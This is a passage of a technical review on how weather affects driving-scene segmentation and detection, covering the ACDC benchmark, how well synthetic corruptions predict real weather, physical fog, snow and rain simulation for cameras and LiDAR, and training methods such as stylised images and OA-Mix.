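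Weather accounts for only part of the loss. ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in its camera and streets, and the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. DeepLabv3+ trained only on ACDC's daytime fog images scored 40.7 at night, against 25.0 for the version trained on Cityscapes. Daytime fog images teach a network little about darkness, so some of the 15.7-point difference probably comes from training on images from the same camera and region. The extended version of ACDC includes labelled clear-weather images, which make it possible to measure directly how much of the loss comes from the camera and region.

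In the same experiment, a DeepLabv3+ trained only on night images scored 58.5 in fog, 55.6 in rain and 49.6 in snow, while versions trained only on fog, rain or snow scored between 38.0 and 46.0 at night. Training on night images therefore transferred better to the other conditions than training on any of those conditions transferred to night, which is useful to know when planning which data to collect. Training one network on all four conditions usually worked better than training a separate network for each.

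### Current scores, and whether night is still hardest

Large pretrained networks can now score high without the labels from bad conditions that Sakaridis and colleagues considered indispensable in 2021. *SoMA* (2024) starts from DINOv2, which Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled general images. It freezes the early layers and changes only the least important components of the weights in the rest, so most of what DINOv2 has learned stays intact. The only labelled street scenes *SoMA* uses come from Cityscapes.

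| Model | Training labels | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| LiDSeg | ACDC | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| DINOv2, all weights retrained | Cityscapes | 76.9 | 68.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| SoMA | Cityscapes | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

SoMA scores higher with no ACDC labels than HRNet does with 1,600 labelled images. Retraining all of DINOv2's weights gives nearly the same result as SoMA except at night, where SoMA scores 4.3 points higher. Keeping the general knowledge from pretraining seems to matter most at night, the condition that differs most from Cityscapes. DINOv2's pretraining images very probably included plenty of rain and darkness, so SoMA's score doesn't show that a model can handle bad weather without training on images of it.

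Among networks trained with ACDC labels, the highest score in *LiDSeg*'s comparison (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) is 78.4, from ViT-Adapter, which has more than 320 million parameters. The paper's own network, also called LiDSeg, has 39.5 million and scores 75.1. It processes about 93 images a second at half the Cityscapes resolution on the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. Small networks trained without bad-weather labels still score much lower. In *Semantic Prism*'s comparison, the compact SegFormer-B0 scored 46.5 on the validation images after training on Cityscapes alone, little better than RefineNet's 43.7 on the test images in 2021. For a car with limited computing power, labelled images of bad conditions are therefore still worth their cost. Networks can also be adapted with unlabelled ACDC images, and *Ultra* (2026) reaches 73.0 that way.

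Night is still the hardest condition for every model in the table, though by less than before. RefineNet trained on Cityscapes scored 23.6 points lower at night than in its best condition, compared with 12.4 for HRNet trained on ACDC and 7.0 for SoMA. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also combines large pretrained networks with Cityscapes labels, but still scores much lower at night (57.9) than in fog (83.7). Its scores may come from a different part of ACDC, so only the gap between them is informative here.

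Leta and colleagues suggest that night is harder because it affects an image's channels less uniformly. Fog, rain and snow mostly scatter and weaken light, which changes the channels in a similar way (the correlation between them is above 0.8). At night the correlation is only about 0.5, because street lamps and headlights colour the scene unevenly and sensor noise is strong. Night images also retain little fine detail for a network to recover. The weak correlation particularly hurts LiDSeg, which corrects whole channels at a time, but poor light and noise affect any network.

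A second cause is that networks rely on absolute brightness and colour. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average of several blurred versions of each image from the original, which leaves mainly local contrast such as edges. Networks trained on these contrast images kept their accuracy on Cityscapes and did better at night on both ACDC and Dark Zurich, a smaller set of night images. Neither these networks nor those trained on ordinary images had seen night images in training, so some of the usual loss must come from the form of the input rather than missing information.

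In ACDC, a condition's mIoU is a poor guide to its effect on the segmentation of people, which matters more for safety. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition and measured an IoU for people of 53.5 in fog, 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. They attribute the low score in fog to small, distant figures with little contrast. Leta and colleagues found the opposite order for fog and night on the validation images, with about 67 for people in fog and only about 40 at night. The networks differ, and each condition has only about 100 validation images, so the ACDC results are not enough to tell whether fog or darkness is worse for finding pedestrians.

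### Do artificial corruptions predict real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each one twice, once on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and once on ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

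| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The weak results may arise because the artificial corruptions differ from real conditions. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker, and adds none of the noise or glare of a real night. The fog corruption lays a patchy haze over the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Scores under the frost corruption, which overlays a semi-transparent photograph of ice, predict scores in real fog about twice as well as scores under artificial fog do. Since frost does not look like fog, the correlations probably reflect a network's general quality more than how closely a corruption imitates the weather. Better networks tend to do better on both tests,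 and the study does not control for their scores on clean images.

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. A high value means that networks with better scores on one test usually have better scores on the other. It does not depend on where the line lies or, as long as it rises, how steep it is:

$$corr(X,\; a + bY) = corr(X, Y) \quad \text{for } b > 0$$

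Suppose three networks all score 80 on clean images and 60, 50 and 40 on corrupted ones. The correlation between their corrupted and real-weather scores is exactly 1 whether they score 70, 65 and 60 in real weather or 40, 25 and 10. The corrupted images correctly identify the best network in both cases, but the correlation doesn't show whether that network loses 10 points in real weather or 40.

Published scores for DeepLabv3+ show this problem in practice. In Kamann and Rother's tests, it scored 64.1 in artificial fog and 18.8 in artificial snow. In ACDC, the Cityscapes-trained version scored 45.7 in real fog and 42.0 in real snow. The comparison is rough because the backbones and test images may differ, but artificial fog looks too mild and artificial snow far too harsh. Yet snow had the highest correlation of any corruption in Agnihotri and colleagues' study, so a corruption can be good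 for ranking networks even when it gives a badly wrong estimate of how much their scores drop.

The results support using the corruptions to discard weak networks from a large set of candidates, but not Agnihotri and colleagues' broader conclusion that researchers need not collect images of real bad conditions. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in ACDC scores (0.76 squared), so two networks with similar scores on the corruptions could easily rank in the opposite order on ACDC. For fog and night, the shares are only 12 and 7 per cent. Agnihotri and colleagues accept in their introduction that a weak correlation would make extensive tests in real conditions necessary, and by that standard fog and night still need such tests.

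The claim also assumes that the relationship will hold for networks unlike those in the study, which were all trained on Cityscapes. Rankings can depend strongly on the training data, as HRNet moved from last place to first after training on ACDC. Checking whether results on the corruptions still track results in real weather for newer networks requires new real images. A ranking also doesn't show how much a car misses in fog, which anyone deciding whether it may drive there needs to know.

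### What the other datasets add

Sakaridis and colleagues counted the labelled images for each condition in the earlier segmentation datasets. The table shows the main ones.

| Dataset | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 | 19 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 | 3 |
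| WildDash | 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 19 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 |

BDD100K covers more varied roads and cameras than ACDC. About 40 per cent of its object detection images were taken at night, but only 3 per cent of its 10,000 segmentation images were. Its annotators labelled bad-weather images in the same way as clear ones, without a matching clear view of the same scene, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider these labels unreliable. Dark Zurich introduced the matched images and invalid masks that ACDC later extended to other conditions.

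*Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) pools small sets of bad-weather images from BDD100K, WildDash2, Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving into a more varied benchmark called ACG. It tests whether a network trained on ACDC also works on images from other cameras and places. The benchmark excludes networks trained on any of the four source datasets.

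Other datasets add sensors. CADC, from the University of Waterloo, contains winter drives recorded with eight cameras and a LiDAR, and labels road users with 3D boxes. For Boreas, a team at the University of Toronto drove the same route repeatedly over a year with a camera, LiDAR and radar, mainly to test how well a car can locate itself as the seasons change. MUSES, from ETH Zurich, is closest to ACDC and has pixel labels for 2,500 scenes. Its sensors include LiDAR, radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. DENSE and K-Radar also combine several sensors in bad weather, but for object detection.

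MUSES records fog, rain and snow both by day and at night. Images of bad weather at night are otherwise scarce. ACDC excludes them by design, and Raincouver's 95 rainy night images are labelled with only three classes. A network can therefore do well on ACDC's rain images and on its night images without having been tested on a wet road at night, where headlights reflect off the surface and drops scatter the glare. None of ACDC, BDD100K and MUSES has a separate category for low sun shining into the lens.

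## Foggy Cityscapes and LiDAR weather simulation

Foggy Cityscapes is a copy of the Cityscapes street images with fog added by a physical model of how light travels through droplets. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool introduced it in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) so that researchers could train and test networks in fog without labelling foggy images. Cars and people stay where they were, so the original labels still apply, and any difference between a detector's scores on the clear and foggy copies comes from the added fog. Later simulators apply the same idea to rain and to LiDAR scans.

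### The camera fog equation

Droplets scatter some of an object's light out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight from the surroundings into it. This added light is the airlight. If every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that is left, the share *t* that survives a distance *ℓ* falls exponentially, and airlight makes up the rest of what the camera records:

$$t = e^{-\beta \ell}, \qquad I = R\,t + L\,(1 - t)$$

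Here *R* is the object's colour in clear air, *L* is the colour of the airlight and *I* is the colour in the foggy image. The attenuation coefficient β sets the thickness of the fog. By convention, visibility is the distance at which *t* has dropped to 5 per cent, or 2.996/β.

For β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres. The camera receives 37 per cent of the light from an object 50 metres away and 14 per cent from one 100 metres away. If a dark coat of brightness 50 is in front of a wall of brightness 150, and the airlight is 200, then at 50 metres the coat appears at 145 and the wall at 182. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 37, and at 100 metres it is 14. The simple fog filter in Cityscapes-C does not model this loss of contrast with distance.

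### Why the method needs depth

Applying the equation requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Cityscapes was recorded with a pair of cameras, and matching their images gives an estimate of distance, but the estimate is missing over large areas and contains gross errors.

Distance errors show most clearly at the outlines of objects. Suppose a car is 20 metres away and the building behind it is 60 metres away, again with β = 0.02. The car's pixels should be 33 per cent airlight and the building's 70 per cent. If the program assigns the building's distance to a strip along the car's edge, the car gets a pale rim that real fog would not produce.

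Sakaridis and colleagues therefore repair the distances first. Their program discards distances where the two camera images differ in colour, then divides the image into about 2,000 small patches and fits a flat plane to each patch that has enough good distances. A patch with too few gets the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, the program smooths the map of *t* but keeps it sharp at the edges in the colour image.

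To measure how much the repair helped, they trained a segmentation network on synthetic fog made with different ways of filling the holes in the depth data, then tested it on real foggy photographs. The network scored an mIoU of 34.9 without any fog training, 36.2 when each hole was filled with the nearest known distance, and 37.8 with the full repair. With a constant learning rate, however, all the fog-trained versions scored below 34.9, so the training schedule mattered at least as much as the depth repair.

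Fog added to a sunny scene looks unrealistic even with perfect depth data, because the hard shadows and high contrast remain visible. Of the 3,475 finely labelled Cityscapes training and validation images, only 550 had both an overcast sky and a reliable estimate of the airlight. Fog was also added to another 20,000 coarsely labelled images without checking for these conditions.

### What the fog does to a detector

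Michaelis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on clear Cityscapes images at three of the fog densities.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Light arriving from 50 m | AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | | 100% | 36.4 | |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 18.7 | 51% |

One passage of their paper misprints the last coefficient as 0.2, which would mean a visibility of 15 metres. A weather station or a car can measure visibility but not a severity level. The detector loses a sixth of its score when visibility is 600 metres, in fog that many drivers would hardly slow down for.

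The figures are still estimates for simulated fog. The clean score covers the whole validation set, so the test probably includes sunny scenes that Sakaridis and colleagues considered unsuitable. The equation also assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere and that airlight has one colour throughout the image, which generally holds only by day. It omits the glow around headlamps, water on the lens and camera noise. The weak correlation between artificial and real fog described in the ACDC section concerned the simpler filter, so it is not evidence for or against this model.

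### Does training on simulated fog help in real fog?

The real test set, Foggy Driving, has only 101 images, half taken with a phone camera around Zurich and half from the web. RefineNet, trained on clear Cityscapes, scored 44.3 mIoU on them. Further training on 498 of the carefully selected synthetic foggy images raised this to 46.3. Adding the other 20,000 synthetic images, with labels a network predicted from the clear originals, raised it to 49.7.

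Detection improved less evenly. Training a Fast R-CNN on light simulated fog raised its AP for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but left its AP for people at 10.3. The test used only the 33 finely labelled images, so both results are weak evidence, and neither shows a gain in pedestrian safety that a developer could cite.

The density of the training fog also matters. On simulated images, networks performed well in fog lighter than their training fog, but their scores dropped in thicker fog. On the real photographs, training at β = 0.005 or 0.01 worked better than at 0.02, presumably because most of those scenes show light or medium fog. Defogging the images with software before segmentation gave no reliable benefit.

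In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) avoided the depth problem by starting from 25,000 street scenes rendered entirely by computer. Models trained on these scenes outperformed earlier approaches on real fog, and combining the scenes with the earlier data improved results further.

### Fog in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, write α for the attenuation coefficient and keep β for the share of light that fog sends back. An object at distance $R_0$ whose echo had intensity *i* in clear air now returns

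$$i_{hard} = i\,e^{-2\alpha R_0}$$

In fog with an attenuation coefficient α of 0.02 per metre, 37 per cent of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches a camera, but only 14 per cent of the LiDAR echo remains because the pulse travels through the fog twice.

The fog also returns an echo of its own. Its strength at measured range *R* is

$$P_{soft}(R) = K\beta \int_0^{T} s(t)\; g\!\left(R - \tfrac{1}{2}ct\right) dt$$

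$$s(t) = \sin^2(\pi t/T), \qquad g(r) = \xi(r)\,e^{-2\alpha r}/r^2 \ \text{ for } r < R_0$$

The factor *K* combines the strength of the pulse with a constant of the sensor. The shape of the pulse is *s*, which lasts *T* = 40 nanoseconds in the simulation, and *c* is the speed of light. The function *g* describes how strongly fog at distance *r* contributes to the echo, and is zero beyond the object because no light gets past it. The function ξ rises from 0 to 1 over roughly the first two metres, where the laser beam and the receiver's field of view do not yet fully overlap. The fog's echo is strongest close to the car because of the $r^2$ in the denominator.

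The scanner records the strongest echo. A nearby wall returns a stronger echo than the fog, but a distant object or open space does not, so the scanner records a false point from the fog instead. In a real scan from the paper, false points fill the open side of a road but not the side where a hill rises next to it.

To turn a clear scan into a foggy one, the program goes through it point by point:

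1. It works out the strength of the original pulse from the point's distance and intensity.
2. It weakens the object's echo by $e^{-2\alpha R_0}$.
3. It calculates the fog's echo every 10 centimetres along the beam and takes the maximum.
4. If the fog's echo is stronger, it moves the point to that range, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2. Otherwise the point stays in place with its reduced intensity.

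Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a neat circle around the sensor.

Hahner and colleagues trained five 3D detectors on clear-weather scans, with and without simulated fog added, and tested them on scans recorded in real fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The table gives AP for cars in KITTI's moderate category, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog | Dense fog, after training with simulated fog |
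|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

Training on simulated fog improves every detector, but it closes only 3 to 13 per cent of the gap between clear weather and dense fog. Some of that gap exists because the two test sets contain different scenes. Much of the rest probably cannot be closed by any training method, because a detector cannot find a car whose echoes never reach the scanner. In light fog, the effect ranges from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.9. For pedestrians in dense fog, three detectors improve and two get worse, including PV-RCNN, which was the best at detecting pedestrians before the fog training.

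The program assumes uniform fog and never deletes a point, even when its echo falls below the noise floor, where a real scanner would report nothing.

### Snowflakes one by one

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that a simulator can treat them as a continuous medium. Snowflakes are large enough to block part of a single beam while leaving the next one untouched. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, therefore scatter individual flakes around the car as small opaque balls, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. For each beam, the program finds the flakes in its path and the share $\theta_j/\Theta$ of the beam's width that each one intercepts. The peak of each echo then follows

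$$P_j \propto \frac{\rho_j\,\theta_j}{\Theta\,R_j^2}$$

where $\rho_j$ is how well the flake or object reflects and $R_j$ its distance. Say a flake 5 metres away covers 2 per cent of the beam, and a car 50 metres away receives the other 98 per cent. If both reflect equally well, the flake's echo is 0.02/25 = 0.0008 and the car's is 0.98/2,500 ≈ 0.0004. The scanner would report a point 5 metres ahead and nothing at 50.

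The program adds up the echoes in each beam, which can overlap because the pulse is several metres long, and moves the point to the highest peak. It leaves beams without a snowflake unchanged. LISA, an earlier simulator, instead weakened all points according to their distance.

Snowfall also tends to leave roads wet, and a film of water reflects the laser away from the car like a mirror. A second program finds the ground in the scan and mixes its dry and wet reflectivity according to the depth of the water $d_w$:

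$$\rho_w = (1-\gamma)\,\rho_{dry} + \gamma\,\rho_{wet}, \qquad \gamma = \min(d_w/d_p,\,1)$$

The depth of the road's surface texture, $d_p$, is set to 1.2 millimetres, so 0.6 millimetres of water gives an even mixture. This program deletes points that fall below the noise floor.

Hahner and colleagues altered one in ten training scans. They tested seven detectors on 1,404 real scans taken in heavy snowfall and averaged each result over three training runs. PV-RCNN's AP for cars rose from 39.7 to 41.8, and the other six detectors gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Accuracy in clear weather hardly changed. These scores are lower than those in the fog table because the test used KITTI's stricter overlap rule.

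The simulation recovered more than a third of the 5.7 points that PV-RCNN had lost between clear weather and heavy snow. Training it with simulated fog instead lowered its heavy-snow score to 38.2, and training it with LISA's simulated snow lowered it to 39.2. Filtering out suspected snowflakes also hurt, because the filter removed real points too. The simulated weather therefore has to match the type of weather on the road. The results give less support for the wet-ground step, since four of the seven detectors did better in heavy snow when trained with simulated flakes alone.

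The simulation leaves out snow lying on roads or parked cars, ice on the scanner's cover and clouds of snow thrown up by traffic. In one motorway scene with such a cloud, the PV-RCNN trained with the simulation still found the car ahead, while versions trained in other ways missed it, but a single scene is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

### Rain: streaks, drops and wet roads

For cameras, rain combines a fog-like haze with visible streaks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, calculate that even at 50 millimetres an hour only 1.24 per cent of drops are large enough in the image to cover a pixel. The rest act together as haze. The share of light that gets through is

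$$t = e^{-0.312\,r^{0.67}\,d}$$

for a rainfall of *r* millimetres an hour and a distance *d* in kilometres. At 50 millimetres an hour, 65 per cent of the light from an object 100 metres away still arrives, slightly more than in the lightest fog of Foggy Cityscapes.

A particle simulator then calculates where each larger drop starts and ends during the exposure. For each drop, the program picks a matching streak from an existing image library, stretches it along the drop's path and blurs it if the drop is out of focus. The streak's brightness depends on light that the drop gathers from a 165-degree field, much wider than the camera's view, so the program has to estimate the surroundings from the one image it has.

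Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) added rendered rain to KITTI and Cityscapes in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. At 200 millimetres an hour, a rate that usually lasts only minutes outside the tropics, each of the six detectors lost between 12 and 30 per cent of its score. Segmentation scores fell far more. ESPNet was among the best three segmentation networks in clear weather, but it lost 85 per cent of its score and came last.

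The renderer leaves the road dry and the sky bright. It also draws rain streaks even where an object should hide them. To get wet roads and dark skies, Tremblay and colleagues trained a generative model, CycleGAN, on clear and rainy nuScenes images. One of its networks repaints clear images as rainy ones, while another learns to distinguish the results from real photographs. They also tried a hybrid that repaints the image, then draws physically simulated streaks on it. For each kind of rain, the table shows how realistic 67 people found it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mAP on real images of a YOLOv2 detector trained with it.

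| Added rain | Realism | mAP, real clear images | mAP, real rainy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Physical streaks and haze | 0.44 | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| Generative | 0.68 | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Hybrid | 0.52 | 30.6 | 19.7 |

Real photographs of rain scored 0.77. The generative images looked by far the most convincing, but training on them helped only about half as much as training on physical rain. The real rainy images, 609 frames from 15 scenes, show gloomy skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. Training with streaks therefore helped even on images that had none, perhaps because streaks force a detector to rely on features that survive partial occlusion. A different table in the same paper gives the untrained detector 24.7 in clear weather and 11.1 in rain, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

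The generative model also blurred whole images, apparently because it had learned to reproduce the drops on the lens, and in one street scene it added the reflection of a pole that did not exist. Users cannot control the amount of rain it generates, so it cannot be used to measure how a detector's score changes with rainfall.

### CascadeRS and the surface of the road

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presents CascadeRS, which calculates the appearance of wet surfaces instead of repainting the image with a generative model. Existing networks estimate depth and mark the ground. The program then mirrors the upper part of the image onto the road, blurs the reflection, and adds puddles with irregular random outlines, followed by fog and ten layers of rain streaks at different distances. Because it mirrors everything across a single line, the far edge of the ground,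 a nearby car's reflection will not begin at its tyres as it should.

In a study, 77 people ranked CascadeRS's images as more realistic than those of three other simulators, including the generative model TPSeNCE and Halder and colleagues' renderer, which came last. The advantage over TPSeNCE depends on the measure. When people rated images one at a time, about 60 per cent of the ratings for both were in the top two of five grades. Another measure, FID, compares the statistics of image features in two collections, and lower values mean a closer match. On a general set of rain photographs, CascadeRS scored 98 and TPSeNCE 114. On ACDC, TPSeNCE did better, with 112 against 123 for CascadeRS. Tijink and colleagues attribute this to drops on the lens, which are common in ACDC and in TPSeNCE's training images but absent from CascadeRS. CascadeRS also does not cover rain at night.

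Adding reflections lowered the segmentation scores of networks trained on clear images more than any other surface effect did. Training a SegFormer network on Cityscapes with 9 per cent CascadeRS images barely changed its mIoU in ACDC's real rain, from 42.6 to 42.7, but a score that weights each class by its share of pixels rose from 78.2 to 80.6. With 30 per cent synthetic images, the IoU rose by about 10 points for road and 13 for pavement, while rare classes such as bicycles fluctuated or got worse. An object detector trained on the images showed no clear benefit in real rain. Training on these images may help a car recognise wet road, which is useful for planning a path, but there is no sign that it would help the car find more cyclists.

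### Generative editing and the labels

Recent generative tools are much more capable than CycleGAN. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Gen4Seg, which changes the weather, colours or materials in a photograph according to a written instruction. It uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. Training on Gen4Seg's images improved segmentation of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images, though the benchmarks consist of general photographs, not street scenes.

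The main difficulty for Yin and colleagues is what they call "edits leakage", where the model alters parts of the image it should have left alone. If it paints over a distant pedestrian while adding snow, the label still says that someone is there, and a network that correctly finds nobody is scored as having missed a person. Yin and colleagues restrict the edits with object masks, then discard poor images and exclude doubtful regions from scoring. In a safety test, excluding those regions could also hide real failures, because the regions hardest to edit may include the small or half-hidden people that a detector is most likely to miss. Physical overlays avoid edits leakage because they leave each object in place and dim it by a known amount.

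## Stylised training images and other defences against unseen corruptions

Developers cannot foresee every condition a car will meet, so researchers have looked for changes to the training images, the camera image or the network that improve robustness in general. One of the simplest is stylised training, in which a program repaints the training images in the style of paintings. Michaelis and colleagues tested it on Cityscapes-C, where a Faster R-CNN trained the standard way had lost two thirds of its score.

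### How repainting removes texture but keeps shape

Michaelis and colleagues used a method called AdaIN. A network first converts the photograph and a painting into grids of features, with one channel for each kind of pattern. In every channel, AdaIN then replaces each value *x* from the photograph with

$$x' = \sigma_s\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation across the photograph, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the same quantities for the painting. A second network converts the altered features back into an image.

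Suppose a channel responds to fine streaks, and its values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting. A value of 4 in the photograph is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 11, which is two standard deviations above the painting's mean. The channel still responds most strongly in the same places, but its mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. Doing this across many channels replaces the original surfaces with brushwork and leaves the outlines of cars and people roughly where they were, so the original boxes still fit and the images don't need new labels.

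The program picks a painting at random for each image, so a car can have almost any texture. Texture no longer predicts the class, and the network has to rely more on outlines. Noise, snow and JPEG compression mainly destroy fine texture, so a detector that relies on shape should lose less accuracy. This explanation is not settled. *Suppress and Diversify* cites larger evaluations that contradict several accounts of robustness based on texture and shape, and stylised images may also help by making the training data more varied.

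### What stylised training gained

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the standard images, on stylised images only, and on both together.

| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes-C | COCO, clean | COCO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 36.3 | 18.2 |
| Stylised only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 |

Training on both original and stylised images raised the corrupted score on Cityscapes by 41 per cent and barely lowered the clean score, though it doubled the number of training images. On COCO, it raised corrupted AP by 2.2 points but lowered clean AP by 1.7. Stylised images alone were a poor choice because, on COCO, the detector trained on them found fewer objects in corrupted images than the standard detector did, even though it kept a larger share of its clean score (66 per cent, against 50).

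None of the training images contained the benchmark's corruptions, so this is a fair test on unseen ones. Michaelis and colleagues also tested the detectors on Foggy Cityscapes and on real images from BDD100K. The table's last column gives the gain as a share of the points the standard detector lost.

| Test images | Standard | Both | Gain | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 21% |
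| Simulated fog, 600 m visibility | 30.2 | 32.2 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 12% |

In real rain the score rose from 27.6 to 28.0. The gain in dense simulated fog was more than seven times the gain on real night images. The standard detector lost less at night than in that fog, so there was less to recover, but training on stylised images also recovered a much smaller share of the night-time loss. Such fog weakens outlines without moving or breaking them, which suits a detector that relies on shape. Darkness also brings sensor noise, glare and areas with no detail. BDD100K's training images are more varied than those of Cityscapes, so stylised copies may have had less to add.

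Michaelis and colleagues correctly emphasise that stylised training improved every result in real and simulated weather, but gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points, each measured on 725 images, could be chance. Stylised training is easy for a developer to add, but it does not justify driving in conditions that the system could not handle before.

### Why training on one corruption rarely helps with another

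Training on the expected corruption is the most direct defence, and it can work in real weather. Training with rendered rain, for example, improved Tremblay and colleagues' YOLOv2 detector. But the benefit often does not carry over to other corruptions, and the training can even make detection worse. PV-RCNN did worse in real snow after training with simulated fog.

A likely reason is that different corruptions need different corrections. A network can reduce the effect of noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. In a blurred image, neighbouring pixels are already averaged, so the network has to pick up the faint differences that remain, and more averaging would weaken them further.

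Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes with several kinds of altered images and tested it on Cityscapes-C. Their scores show how specific the benefit can be.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Brightness | Fog | Glass blur | Gaussian noise | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 15.4 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
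| Photometric distortion | 42.7 | 16.9 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 18.1 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 18.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 20.8 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 18.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| OA-Mix and OA-Loss | 43.4 | 21.8 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 6.1 |

Photometric distortion randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colour of training images. It raised scores under brightness changes and fog by 6 to 7 points, but barely helped with noise or snow and made the detector worse under glass blur. Brightness is one of the benchmark's corruptions, so part of the gain comes from training on images similar to the test images.

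### Mixing many mild changes

AugMix is meant to avoid this narrowness by combining many changes. It sends copies of an image through chains of random operations, such as rotations and colour changes, and blends the results with the original. The method comes from image classification, where an object's exact position does not matter. In detection, a rotated copy can leave a faint second car outside the labelled box. AugMix gains 2.7 points on corrupted images but loses 2.7 on clean ones, a loss that Lee and colleagues attribute to such unclear object positions.

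Their own method, OA-Mix, applies different operations to different regions. It keeps geometric changes within an object's box, so that the object stays where the label says it is. For each region it then blends the altered and original images:

$$I' = m\,I_{aug} + (1-m)\,I_{orig}$$

The program draws the weight *m* at random, but tends to give the original more weight for objects with little distinctive detail, which a strong change could wipe out. With one blending rule for all objects, the network scored 41.6 on clean images and 19.7 on corrupted ones. Adjusting the rule to each object raised these scores to 42.7 and 20.8. OA-Loss is an extra training penalty that pushes the network to make the same predictions for the original and altered versions of an image, and to learn features that separate the classes. It added another point on corrupted images.

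Lee and colleagues' best detector, which was not trained on the benchmark's corruptions, scores only 8.2 AP under Gaussian noise and 6.1 AP in artificial snow, so it still misses most objects in these images.

The OA-Mix paper's comparison with stylised training is misleading. The paper lists stylised training at 36.3 on clean images and 17.2 on corrupted ones, and concludes that it reduces clean accuracy. Michaelis and colleagues reported these figures for training on both original and stylised images, starting from a weaker detector that scored 36.4 on clean images. Measured against their own baselines, stylised training gained 5.0 points on corrupted images and OA-Mix gained 5.4, and neither noticeably lowered the clean score.

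Lee and colleagues also trained a detector with a larger backbone on sunny daytime images and tested it in other conditions. Their full method raised its mAP on clear nights from 34.4 to 38.0, and its average across night, fog and two kinds of rainy scene from 26.2 to 31.8. The foggy images include simulated ones from Foggy Cityscapes. These gains come mainly from better detection overall, since the score on sunny days rose even more, from 48.1 to 55.8, and the gap between sunny days and the average for the other conditions grew from 21.9 to 24.0 points.

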